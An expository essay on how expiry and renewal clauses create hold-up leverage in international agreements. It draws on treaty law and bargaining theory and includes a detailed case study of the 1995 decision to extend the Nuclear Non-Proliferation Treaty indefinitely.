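# Expiry and renewal clauses as points of leverage in international agreements

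## What is a hold-up point in an international agreement?

Some international agreements last indefinitely, and others end on a set date unless their members decide to continue them. In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons, replaced its initial 25-year term with an unlimited one. By contrast, the United Nations Security Council allowed aid convoys to enter Syria without the Syrian government's consent, but only for six months or a year at a time. That permission ended in July 2023, when Russia vetoed another renewal.

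A renewal date becomes a hold-up point when a state whose consent is necessary can withhold it to extract payment or other concessions, because the other states have come to depend on the agreement and would lose heavily without it. A few procedural sentences near the end of the text largely determine whether an agreement has such points and which states can exploit them. Anyone who drafts an AI halt (an international agreement to stop or cap the training of more capable AI systems for a time) has to write those sentences too.

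### The terms

Suppose three friends rent a flat for a year, and the landlord will renew the lease only if all three sign again by 31 August. The end date is an *expiry clause*, a provision that ends an agreement or mandate on a set date unless someone acts to continue it. The need for three signatures is the *renewal rule*, the vote or consent required to continue an agreement past that date. Among states, the rule may be unanimity, a majority, or a majority with vetoes for some members. If the friends don't all sign by 31 August, they have to move out. This is the *default outcome*, the result if no decision is made by the deadline.

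Suppose three housemates must all sign to renew their lease. One has a free room waiting at her sister's, while the other two have just paid for a new kitchen and work around the corner. A party's *lapse payoff* is how well it would do if the agreement ended, and hers is far better than theirs. If she refuses to sign until they give her the largest bedroom at the old rent, she is using *hold-up*, which means demanding a concession for her consent when the others depend on the arrangement. If she instead asks one of them to forgive an old debt, she is using *linkage*, which makes consent on one matter depend on a concession in an unrelated one. A state that hosts a foreign air base is in a similar position when the base agreement comes up for renewal. It can ask for more rent, because the other state cannot move the runways, or it can use linkage and ask for lower tariffs on its textiles.

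Hold-up differs from ordinary bargaining in its timing. Before the first lease, any of the friends could have asked for the largest bedroom, and the others could easily have looked for a different flatmate. A year later, the same request comes with a threat, because the kitchen has been installed and cannot be moved.

Not every refusal to renew is a hold-up. A state may vote against renewal because it wants the arrangement to end, and would reject any offer made for its vote. From the outside, this can look the same as a refusal meant to draw an offer, and a state that hopes for a large offer has some reason to pretend that it would accept none.

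### Four forms of duration

The simplest form is a fixed term that just ends. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) gives the example of the agreements under which the United States supplied surplus farm goods to poorer countries from the 1950s on. The United States and Taiwan concluded four of these between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. There was no renewal to block, but Taiwan still needed a new agreement if it wanted more cotton. Koremenos remarks that the United States could use the promise of a continued relationship, or the threat of ending it, to pursue other foreign policy aims. An agreement without a renewal procedure still gives one side leverage if the other will badly need a new agreement when it ends.

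A term can also be renewable by decision, as the Syrian aid mandate was and most United Nations peacekeeping mandates are. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union also had this form. It ran for fifteen years, and the two sides could agree to extend it for five more. The United States and Russia let it lapse in December 2009. Koremenos recounts in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book, that the United States lost its on-site inspections of Russian nuclear forces as a result, and that more than a year passed before a new treaty restored them. Both governments wanted a successor, but START still expired because expiry was the default and needed nobody's approval.

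With automatic renewal, an agreement continues for a further term unless a party, or a set number of parties, objects. The 1950 alliance treaty between China and the Soviet Union had a thirty-year term and would have continued for another five years if neither side had given notice. China gave notice in 1979, and the alliance ended the following year. Under automatic renewal, a state that wants the agreement to end has to act and accept the blame, while a state that wants it to continue can do nothing. How much this protects the agreement depends on how many objections are needed to stop renewal. If one is enough, a single state can still end the agreement.

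Finally, an agreement may have unlimited duration with periodic review. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention meet to review it about every five years. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held similar reviews since 1975, and they kept them when they made the treaty's duration unlimited in 1995. A state can disrupt a review conference by refusing to join a final declaration, which may embarrass the others. But every obligation remains in force, so the state has much less leverage than it would have at a renewal.

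### Who can block a decision

When renewal requires a decision, the voting rule determines which states can block it. In the Security Council, a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour out of fifteen and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. Only a permanent member therefore has the leverage to block a renewal alone. The ten elected members do not have a veto, but any seven members of the Council can block a renewal together by withholding their votes.

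Many treaty bodies have no vetoes of this sort and decide by unanimity or by consensus, which people often treat as the same. Strict unanimity requires every member to vote for the proposal, but some bodies relax this. In the Council of the European Union, for example, an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision. Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and the proposal passes without a vote if nobody does. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement similarly defines consensus as existing when no member present at the meeting formally objects.

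A single member can block a decision under either unanimity or consensus, but under consensus it has to object aloud, in front of the others. A government that dislikes a proposal but doesn't want to block it can stay silent or stay away, then tell its public that it never voted for the result. Consensus also leaves the chair some room for judgement. At the 2010 United Nations climate conference in Cancún, the chair declared the decisions adopted over Bolivia's objection, on the ground that consensus did not give one country a veto. A state that counts on blocking by consensus may therefore be in a less secure position than it would be under a formal vote.

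### Why the default outcome matters

Blocking power is the power to prevent a decision. Its value to each party depends on what happens when there is no decision.

Suppose fourteen members of the Security Council want to keep an arms embargo and one permanent member wants to end it. If the embargo expires after twelve months unless the Council renews it, that member can end it by vetoing the renewal. If the embargo has no end date, the member has to propose repeal, which will fail because it needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

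The preferences could also be reversed, with fourteen members wanting to end the embargo and one permanent member wanting to keep it. With the twelve-month limit, the embargo would end because its only supporter could not collect the nine votes needed to renew it. Without the limit, that member could veto the repeal and keep the embargo in force for as long as it wanted. This is the *reverse veto*, a veto holder's power to keep a measure with no expiry date in force by blocking the decision to end it.

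When the membership and voting rule stay the same, the duration clause determines which side can win with one vote. Blocking power helps those who want to end a measure if it expires unless renewed, and those who want to keep it if it continues until repealed.

Removing an expiry clause transfers leverage rather than abolishing it. If a measure will lapse unless renewed, a veto holder can demand concessions from the states that rely on it in exchange for agreeing to renew. If the measure continues by default, a veto holder can instead demand concessions from the states that bear its burdens in exchange for releasing them. The drafters' choice therefore depends partly on whether ending the measure too early or too late would be worse, and partly on their guess about which states will be on each side when the time comes.

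### What treaty law adds

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides the background rules for treaties between states. A Security Council mandate is not a treaty, and its duration depends on the wording of the resolution. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, distinguishes termination, in which a treaty ceases to exist for all its parties, from withdrawal (or denunciation), in which one state leaves and a multilateral treaty normally stays in force among the rest.

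Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows termination or withdrawal either under the treaty's own provisions or at any time with the consent of all the parties. An expiry clause is one such provision, so the treaty ends on the set date without further consent. If a treaty has no end date and no termination procedure, it can end by agreement only if every party consents. Such a treaty therefore continues by default, and any party that wants to keep it can block an agreed termination.

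If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that leaves on either ground must give twelve months' notice. According to Helfer, the wording was an uneasy compromise within the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the Convention. In 1957 one of its rapporteurs, Gerald Fitzmaurice, proposed a presumption that such treaties last indefinitely and end only by mutual agreement, with exceptions for types such as alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963 his successor, Humphrey Waldock, rejected so general a presumption and instead listed types of treaty that a state could leave, including trade treaties and alliances, and types that should continue indefinitely, including boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties. The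 drafters disagreed over the lists and fell back on the intentions of the parties and the nature of the treaty, both of which are open to dispute.

North Korea tested these rules in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee answered that the Covenant did not permit withdrawal. It considered the omission deliberate because states negotiating related agreements in the same period had included exit clauses. The Secretary-General reached the same result under Article 54, concluding that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties consented. On that reading, any one of them could have kept North Korea formally bound. As Helfer explains, a state that stops performing after an invalid exit remains a party and may be in breach.

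Many treaties contain an exit clause, which can also be a source of leverage. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60 percent had one, although more than half of the security agreements did not. He warns that states may use such clauses opportunistically, or credibly threaten to, when compliance becomes burdensome. A state that withdraws leaves the agreement in place for the others, whereas a state that blocks a renewal requiring unanimity ends it for everyone. This difference matters less when the departing state is so important that the others see no point in continuing without it.

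### How common end dates are

More than half of the international agreements in a random sample studied by Koremenos have a finite duration. She drew the 234 agreements, dating from 1925 to 2004, from the United Nations Treaty Series, the official collection of registered treaties. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. *The Continent of International Law* (2016) puts the share with a finite duration at just over half for environmental agreements and over 80 percent for economic ones. Koremenos reads these end dates as deliberate departures from the Vienna Convention's presumption that agreements last indefinitely. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she explains them mainly as insurance against an uncertain future.

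The finding is sound, but features of the sample limit what we can infer from it about hold-up. Economic agreements made up nearly half of an earlier version of the sample (71 of 145), and their high share raises the overall figure. Koremenos (2009), in a working paper also titled *The Continent of International Law*, counted an agreement once however often its members extended it, but treated a renegotiated agreement as a new one. A treaty that survived ten tense renewals would therefore appear once, while the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 and each of its renegotiated successors could appear separately.

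A treaty's finite term also doesn't show what its renewal rule is, and that rule determines whether one state can hold up the rest. Helfer notes that most of the treaties in the earlier version of the sample were bilateral. The question of hold-up hardly arises between two parties, because either can stop a negotiated renewal by refusing to sign. In agreements among many states, however, the drafters can decide whether one refusal should be enough to block renewal.

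## How much can a state demand for agreeing to a renewal?

A state whose consent is necessary for renewal can demand at most what the other members would lose if the agreement lapsed, because they would do better to let it end than to concede more. The state can usually get much less than this. How much it gets depends mainly on what it would lose itself and on whether anyone else could supply the missing vote. Economists first worked out this reasoning for cases such as printing presses and school budgets.

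### Investments that cannot be moved

The standard account of hold-up comes from work on why firms buy their suppliers. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) imagine a man who installs a printing press for a publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day. Running the press costs him $1,500 a day and the investment another $4,000, so he just breaks even. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can push the rent down almost to $3,500, because the owner has no better offer. If there were no second publisher nearby, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press, which would then be worth $1,000 a day after running costs, and the amount at risk would rise from $2,000 to $3,000 a day.

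The owner of the press can make threats too. Because a newspaper cannot wait for another press, he could demand a higher rent and threaten to remove the one it uses. Klein and colleagues consider this threat credible even if it breaks the contract, because even a short interruption would cost the publisher a great deal. They suggest that this may be why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers, who can plan ahead and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally don't.

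Klein and colleagues build on the economist Oliver Williamson, who called the problem "ex post small numbers opportunism". There may be many possible partners before a deal but only a few after it. Klein's *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988) later described the same problem as the "hold-up" potential of investments specific to one firm.

States also make investments of this kind. One may dismantle a missile factory because a treaty limits its rival's missiles, and another may build a port for trade that a treaty permits. If the treaty then lapsed, they would be worse off than if they had never signed it, so they would concede more to renew it.

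### The worse the default, the higher the price

The default outcome affects how much a state can demand even when nobody has invested anything. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, study an official, such as a school superintendent, who offers voters a take-it-or-leave-it budget and wants the largest one that will pass. Suppose a voter wants the schools to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If rejection leaves the budget at $9 million, she will accept at most $11 million. If rejection leaves the schools with nothing, she will accept up to $20 million. Romer and Rosenthal draw what they call the seemingly perverse conclusion that voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because he can then no longer threaten them with an empty budget.

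In Oregon before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its levy often had to fall back on little or no spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. School levies are a long way from diplomacy, but the case is useful evidence because the default changed while districts still had to ask voters to approve a levy.

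A state that can block a renewal has a veto, whereas the Oregon officials had the power to propose. The two positions become similar when the state waits until shortly before the deadline to say what it wants in return for its vote, leaving the others no time to bargain. The others must then accept the demand or let the agreement expire, much as Oregon voters had to accept the officials' proposal or leave the schools without a budget.

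Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, makes a related point about unanimity in West German federalism and the European Community. When governments first negotiate a joint arrangement, each remains free to act alone if they fail to agree, so any government that sees no benefit will stay out or ask for payment. Once the arrangement is running, the existing policy normally continues unless every member agrees to change it, so any one member can keep it in place. Scharpf uses this to explain why the Community's farm subsidies survived long after their costs had become excessive. An expiry clause returns the members to the founders' position at each expiry date, except that some have by then invested in the arrangement and can no longer leave without serious loss.

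### The price when everyone must agree

Let *g_i* be state *i*'s gain from renewal over its lapse payoff, and let *S* be the sum of the gains of all *n* states. Assume that the states can pay one another and have equal bargaining power, so that each ends up with an equal share of the total, *S*/*n*. Harstad (2008), in *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, uses the same equal split for negotiations over emissions, and notes that it follows from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how parties divide a joint gain. Since state *i* already gets *g_i* from the renewal itself, the payment that brings it up to its share is

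*S*/*n* − *g_i*

A negative result means the state pays. *S*/*n* is also the average gain, so a state receives money if it gains less than average from renewal and pays if it gains more.

Suppose renewal is worth 10 to state A, 8 to state B and nothing to state C. The total is 18, so each state's share is 6. To reach that split, A pays C 4 and B pays C 2. The table adds three variations.

| Case | Gains of A, B and C | Total | Equal share | Payments |
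|---|---|---|---|---|
| C gains nothing | 10, 8, 0 | 18 | 6 | A pays 4, B pays 2, C receives 6 |
| C loses 3 | 10, 8, −3 | 15 | 5 | A pays 5, B pays 3, C receives 8 |
| C loses 18 | 10, 8, −18 | 0 | 0 | A pays 10, B pays 8, C receives 18 |
| A has invested more | 16, 8, 0 | 24 | 8 | A pays 8, B pays nothing, C receives 8 |

When C loses 3 from renewal, it receives a larger payment but is left with less, because 3 of the 8 covers its loss and only 5 remains. If C loses 18, the payment equals everything A and B gain. If it loses more than 18, no deal is possible, because any payment large enough to compensate C would leave A and B together worse off than if the agreement lapsed. In the last row, A would lose 6 more from a lapse, perhaps because it has closed a factory, and the payment to C rises by a third of that, or 2.

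The formula also shows why C might lie. If C gains nothing from renewal but persuades the others that it loses 3, it receives 8 instead of 6 and has no actual loss to cover. Its payment rises with the loss it claims, until the claim exceeds 18 and the others give up.

Each additional state that can block renewal leaves less for the states that want it. If a fourth state also gains nothing from renewal but has to sign, the equal share falls to 4.5. C receives less, but A and B now give up 9 between them instead of 6. With seven such states, everyone's share would be 2, and A and B would give up 14 of their 18.

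The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal bargaining power. If C could make a final offer that A and B had no time to counter, it could ask for nearly 18. If A and B could make the final offer, C would get almost nothing. The formula gives a reasonable point between these extremes.

The assumption that states can pay each other is also doubtful. Governments seldom buy a vote with cash. If they use linkage instead, offering a concession on another issue, A may lose 4 from the concession while C gains only 2. Scharpf describes losses that no side payment can adequately cover, such as a loss of sovereignty or a loss whose size and timing nobody can predict. An agreement may therefore lapse even though its members would gain overall from renewing it.

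### When two votes out of three are enough

Now suppose that any two of the three states can renew the agreement for all of them. With gains of 10, 8 and 0, A and B both want renewal and can pass it without C. If B withheld its vote to demand payment from A, as C did before, A could turn to C, which loses nothing by voting yes and would do so for a token sum. B would lose 8 if the agreement lapsed, so it would rather vote yes for nothing than let the renewal fail. Competition between B and C to supply the second vote pushes the amount A must pay towards zero.

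The price doesn't always fall that far. If renewal were worth 10 to A but cost B and C 3 each, A would still have to pay one of them, though it could make them compete and settle for a little over 3. If both had to agree, the formula would give each of them about 4.3, and A would pay nearly 9 in total.

A majority rule also lets states impose losses on each other. In the case where C loses 3 from renewal, it received 8 under unanimity. Under the two-vote rule, A and B outvote C, and it loses 3 without compensation. Scharpf considers unanimity a rational choice for cautious governments in a small group, even though majority voting might benefit them in a particular case.

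Giving C a veto restores most of its leverage. A and B may have more votes than they need, but they cannot renew the agreement without C's consent, which no other state can give.

### What shorter terms change

If the gains in the example cover one year, C collects 6 at each annual renewal. A five-year renewal would be worth five times as much to A and B, so C could ask for about 30 at once. On this simple view, shorter terms divide the same sum into instalments.

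Some losses from a lapse, however, are just as large when the term is short. If a lapse would force A to spend 6 on replacing something it gave up for the agreement, C can demand 2 for renewing, and with annual renewals it can do so every year. Concessions can also accumulate. In the West German case, according to Scharpf, the benefits that each government already received became the minimum it would accept in the next negotiation. The federal government repeatedly had to buy the regional governments' consent, and its share of total revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983.

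Short terms also discourage the investments that make an agreement worth having. Harstad models countries that invest in clean technology and then negotiate their emissions. A country with good technology can cut emissions cheaply, so the others insist that it make most of the cuts. Countries foresee this and invest less, and if the terms are short and the countries numerous, all of them may end up worse off than with no agreement at all. This theoretical result comes from a working paper and assumes that a treaty can set emissions but not investments. Still, it fits the view of Klein and colleagues that short contracts do not solve hold-up. They expect firms exposed to it to make investments that are less specialised, or to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need.

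On the other hand, states agree sooner when cooperation can last only for a short fixed period. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that both want to cooperate but prefer different terms. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, though both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. The longer they expect the terms to last, the more it is worth holding out for better ones. In one of his examples, the favourable deal is 20 percent better than the other and both governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. If they discounted by only 5 percent, the average delay under his formula would be two years instead of one.

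This should make a six-month renewal easier to settle than a ten-year one. But it may not if members expect the terms to set a precedent, because they will then bargain as if much more than six months were at stake.

States that expect a partner to demand payment for renewal may also adjust the first bargain. Fearon does not model renewals, but the states in his model look ahead. If A and B do the same and know that they will have to pay C 6 at the first renewal, they can offer C founding terms worth 6 less. C should accept, since it will get the 6 back later. The expiry clause would then change when C receives its payment, but not how much it receives overall.

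A discount at the founding only works if the founders can tell who will be in the strong position when the agreement expires, and if C has something to give up at the start. A war or a change of government during the term can create a blocker nobody anticipated. Klein and colleagues define opportunism as unanticipated, and say that the press owner in their example may have been naive to expect good faith. The discount also doesn't solve the investment problem, because A will still have to concede more at renewal if it invests more.

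### When others can call the bluff

Suppose instead that C gains 7 from renewal. The formula now gives it a payment of only 1.3, and C may not get even that. If A and B refuse to pay and wait for the deadline, C must either sign or lose the 7. If C gained nothing from renewal, it would lose nothing by refusing, and if renewal left it 3 worse off, it would prefer to refuse unless somebody paid it. A threat to refuse is therefore most credible from a state that dislikes the agreement or can easily do without it. Fearon makes the same point when he equates power on an issue with having little to lose from going without cooperation.

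The other parties often do not know how much a lapse would harm the state that is blocking renewal. In Fearon's model, a state proves that it can withstand a lapse by holding out longer than a state more dependent on the agreement would. Before an expiry date, the natural way to hold out is to let the talks run to the last hours. If each side wrongly expects the other to give way, the agreement ends even though everyone wanted it to continue.

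Concern for its reputation may keep a state from carrying out its threat. Klein and colleagues argue that firms rely heavily on the fear of losing future business, because contracts cannot cover every contingency and lawsuits are expensive. A government that uses one renewal to extract concessions may likewise find that others are reluctant to depend on it in the next agreement. This matters less to a government that expects little further cooperation from them, or that knows they cannot avoid dealing with it.

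The other members can sometimes go ahead without a state that holds out for better terms. During the negotiation of the Single European Act, which relaunched the European Community's internal market in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves whenever talks with Britain stalled. Fearon cites this as a case where the risk of exclusion discourages a state from holding out, but he limits the point to states that are not essential to the agreement.

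Threats to leave an arrangement also vary in credibility. According to Scharpf, Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant policy changes in the European Community by threatening to leave, but the same threat would not have been believable from a member with a large economic stake in the Community and a strong political attachment to it.

### Isn't a right to withdraw enough?

Most treaties in Helfer's sample contain an exit clause, and a state that may leave can already demand concessions for staying. If threatening to leave works as well as threatening not to renew, an expiry clause gives a discontented state no extra leverage.

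But a threat to withdraw is usually worth less than a threat to block renewal, because the agreement stays in force for the other parties. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to A and 8 to B with C in it, and 9 and 7 without C. A and B would lose only 2 in total if C left, so the formula gives C about 0.7 for staying. If renewal requires unanimity and C can block it, C can demand 6.

If A and B would give up the agreement without C, C's withdrawal would also deprive them of the full 18. An expiry clause with unanimous renewal therefore adds most to the leverage of members the others could do without, because an indispensable state could already demand as much by threatening to withdraw.

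Even an indispensable state will find it easier to let an agreement lapse than to leave it. A government that withdraws has to announce its decision, usually give notice and, under some treaties, explain its reasons. The notice period gives the other parties time to improve their offer or find substitutes. When an agreement is due to expire, a government whose signature is needed for renewal can decline to sign without notice or justification, and can say that it is still waiting for acceptable terms. This advantage is smaller in a body such as the Security Council, where a permanent member has to cast its veto in public.

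The known date also helps the blocker, which can prepare its demands for when the others are most anxious. Trade negotiations show how strongly a real deadline affects bargaining. Fearon notes that deadlines set by the negotiators themselves had little effect in the rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the key concessions came only just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress expired in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, a similar deadline passed in 1990 without agreement. Congress allowed an extension to June 1993, and that date passed too. An expiry date loses some of its force in the same way if the members expect a *technical rollover*, a short extension on unchanged terms that buys time for negotiation. A date known years ahead also gives the dependent states time to reduce their dependence.

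In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Meyer argues that a state that expects to grow more powerful gives something up by accepting terms that make an agreement hard to leave. By the same reasoning, such a state should welcome an expiry date, because it can then reopen the bargain from a stronger position without having to withdraw. Its partners have good reason to want a long first term or no end date at all.

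## Why was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended indefinitely in 1995?

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995 because most of them wanted or accepted permanence, and the treaty required only a majority. Many non-nuclear states would have preferred periodic renewal, so that they could press the nuclear powers to disarm each time. But most of them also relied on the treaty for their own security, and they never united behind an alternative. The nuclear powers wanted permanence and got it in exchange for political promises, most of them easy to make.

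### What the treaty requires

States signed the treaty in 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970. The five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs. In return, they have a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to share in the technology.

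The treaty provides for inspections to check whether non-nuclear states are keeping their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it has no timetable or inspections for the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. A government that thinks the nuclear powers are moving too slowly can do little except complain at a review conference or withdraw. A vote on the treaty's future gave such governments another way to apply pressure.

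### Where the 25-year term came from

The nuclear-weapon states wanted a permanent treaty from the beginning, according to *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Several states without nuclear weapons, notably Italy, West Germany and Sweden, were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons for ever. They were ready to join in good faith, but they wanted to judge later whether the treaty worked, and to be free to reconsider if it failed to prevent the world of 20 or more nuclear-armed states that President Kennedy had feared.

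The negotiators met this concern with two provisions. The first provided for a review conference every five years. The second, Article X.2, required a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, at which "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty" would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods".

On this account, the clause began as the kind of insurance against an uncertain future that Koremenos describes. The states that asked for it were concerned about their own security and wanted a way out if the treaty failed. By 1995 the same states supported permanence, while developing countries that wanted faster disarmament now favored deciding repeatedly whether to extend the treaty. Harald Müller, an academic who served on the German delegation, recalled that Germany's foreign ministry ended an internal dispute over this change by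 posting the opponent of indefinite extension to the Caucasus.

The reasons for choosing a majority vote are harder to establish than the reasons for a limited term. One plausible reason is that a unanimity rule would have allowed a single party to block either the permanent extension the nuclear powers hoped for or the further trial period the doubters might have preferred.

Article X.2 required a majority of all the parties, not just those present. The treaty had 178 parties when the conference opened, so an option needed 90 votes, and an absence had the same effect as a no vote. The article did not allow the conference to end the treaty immediately, but it left unclear what would happen if no option won a majority.

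### The options in 1995

Indefinite extension would keep the treaty in force with no further decision on renewal. Extension for a single fixed period, such as 25 years, would end the treaty when that period ran out. Rolling periods would follow one another with no final date, in one of two versions that diplomats called "red light" and "green light". The red-light version required a majority vote before each new period, while the green-light version renewed the treaty automatically unless a majority voted to stop it.

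| Option | What happens when a period ends | What it would take to end the treaty, with 178 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | No period ends | No scheduled vote could end it |
| One further fixed period | The treaty ends | Nothing further |
| Rolling periods, positive vote ("red light") | The treaty ends unless a majority renews it | 89 parties withhold their votes |
| Rolling periods, automatic ("green light") | The treaty continues unless a majority objects | 90 parties vote to stop it |

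The last two figures are almost the same, but the two rules treat absent and undecided states in opposite ways. Suppose 70 parties want to continue, 60 want to stop and 48 do not vote. Neither side has the 90 votes it needs, so the treaty ends under the red-light rule and continues under the green-light rule.

Some governments also doubted that rolling periods were lawful. Article X.2 mentions "periods" without explaining how one would lead to the next. Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian diplomat who took part in the conference, later argued that any party could have challenged such an arrangement at any time.

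### South Africa's analysis and South Africa's position

South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 after dismantling a small nuclear arsenal. At a preparatory meeting in September 1994, the chair asked the South African delegation to write a legal analysis of the extension options. Peter Goosen, the foreign ministry official in charge of nuclear matters, presented it in January 1995. By then, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, mostly developing countries outside the Cold War blocs, had suggested a 25-year rollover with or without a vote. Goosen's analysis identified a third option, an endless series of fixed periods with a positive vote before each new one.

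Delegates and commentators mistook this option for South African policy, but the government had not yet considered its position, according to *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026). Du Preez, who worked on the question with Goosen and served on the delegation, blames the *Disarmament Times* and the Acronym Institute for spreading the error. He adds that the option attracted several delegations because it offered something to both camps, extending the treaty in perpetuity while giving non-nuclear states a regular occasion to press for disarmament.

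The misreading contained some truth, since officials in Pretoria favoured the third option. In February, du Preez himself sent the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, a memorandum recommending it, with 15-year periods. He also advised keeping the plan quiet so that South Africa could later mediate. Nzo never approved the memorandum. Meanwhile, a rumour spread that South Africa was leaning towards indefinite extension, partly because some delegates took "in perpetuity" to mean the same thing.

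The government decided its position at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April, two weeks before the conference. Nzo preferred a limited extension, and his adviser Abdul Minty argued for a single fixed period. Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president, overruled them. According to du Preez, Mbeki considered the treaty too important to risk and compared freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation to a basic human right. He proposed that South Africa support indefinite extension without conditions, and a set of principles that would have moral weight but could not endanger the treaty. Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight.

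President Clinton and Colin Powell, the recently retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had written to Nelson Mandela in February to ask for South Africa's support. Du Preez has found no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind. As a member of the delegation, he has an interest in saying so, but he bases his account partly on notes and memoranda from the time.

Goosen explained the reasoning in an interview soon after the decision, published in *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh, 1995). He said South Africa felt safer with the treaty than it had with nuclear weapons, and would not accept conditions that could end the treaty if the nuclear powers failed to meet them. That left political commitments as the only way to press for compliance.

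Participants disagree about who first thought of the principles. At a 2018 meeting of former diplomats and historians in Rotterdam, Sven Jurschewsky of Canada traced them to a conversation with Goosen at a pool table near Southampton. Minty replied that those officials had no authority for such talks, and that the idea came from an internal debate he had led. The transcript in *Extending the NPT?*, edited by Onderco and Nuti (2020), does not settle the question. Goosen said in 1995 that his government had developed the principles internally, but the two delegations were keeping their cooperation secret at the time.

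### The arguments for and against permanence

In 1995 the Acronym Institute reported that many non-nuclear states saw the five-yearly reviews and a periodic extension decision as their "only leverage" over the five nuclear powers. They feared that without a recurring decision, those powers could keep their arsenals forever and never have to answer for it. Several states voiced this fear right after the conference made its decision, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Nigeria's representative objected that an extension with no disarmament timetable "removes the urge speedily to pursue negotiations". Malaysia's representative called it "a carte blanche to the nuclear-weapon States". He would have preferred 25-year rolling periods, which he thought would have kept the treaty going indefinitely while giving the parties a legal basis for judging the nuclear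 powers' conduct.

Egypt objected for a different reason. Its representative told the conference, "For the Treaty to be indefinite, it should be universal". Israel had stayed outside the treaty and had nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit. An indefinite extension would permanently bind Israel's neighbours but not Israel.

Supporters of permanence replied that non-nuclear states had the most to lose from an uncertain treaty. Christopher Westdal, Canada's ambassador for disarmament, contrasted "permanent values" with "temporary, uncertain provisions". He also argued that a permanent treaty would make the nuclear powers' obligation to disarm permanent, so the other parties could hold them to it indefinitely. Japan's representative expected the decision to make the treaty more stable and credible.

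In Rotterdam, Berdennikov went further, saying that the whole system of safeguards would end if the treaty lapsed. A single 25-year extension would have run out in 2020, and he was almost sure that governments could not have agreed on another then. He thought rolling periods would have been no better, because someone would still have had to make a decision at the end of each one. He called both options "a door to a disaster". He made his judgement about 2020 with hindsight, but du Preez, who once recommended rolling periods, also thinks that agreement on a new period might have been impossible by then.

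The leverage argument was weak because ending the treaty would have hurt the states that threatened to do it. Most non-nuclear states needed a long-lasting treaty for their security because it kept their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute observed that they "simultaneously wanted and feared" the power to topple it. They could therefore hardly convince a nuclear power that they would vote to end the treaty because disarmament was too slow.

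### Did the nuclear powers want to take the leverage away?

The 1995 decision deprived the non-nuclear states of a recurring bargaining chip. Du Preez writes that permanence "eroded the leverage built into Article X". It is less certain whether this was also a motive for the decision.

The American and Russian participants in Rotterdam gave other reasons. Thomas Graham, who led the American delegation, said the main reason was fear of proliferation, especially to states hostile to the United States, naming Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Berdennikov feared what would happen when a fixed period ran out. Powell and Clinton gave Mandela similar reasons in letters that du Preez describes. Powell warned that history would judge the parties harshly if they failed to make the treaty permanent. Clinton linked permanence to a nuclear test ban, a ban on producing fissile material for weapons and further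 cuts in the American and Russian arsenals, all of which South Africa wanted.

None of these men said they aimed to remove periodic leverage. But diplomats seldom admit to wanting to weaken the other side, and the Rotterdam participants were speaking 23 years after the event. Private government papers would be better evidence. The meeting's organisers asked archives in Washington and several other capitals to release documents, but the archives had processed only some of the requests by 2018. The documents the organisers collected came mainly from Belgium, Britain, Germany and South Africa, so they can show little about what American officials told each other.

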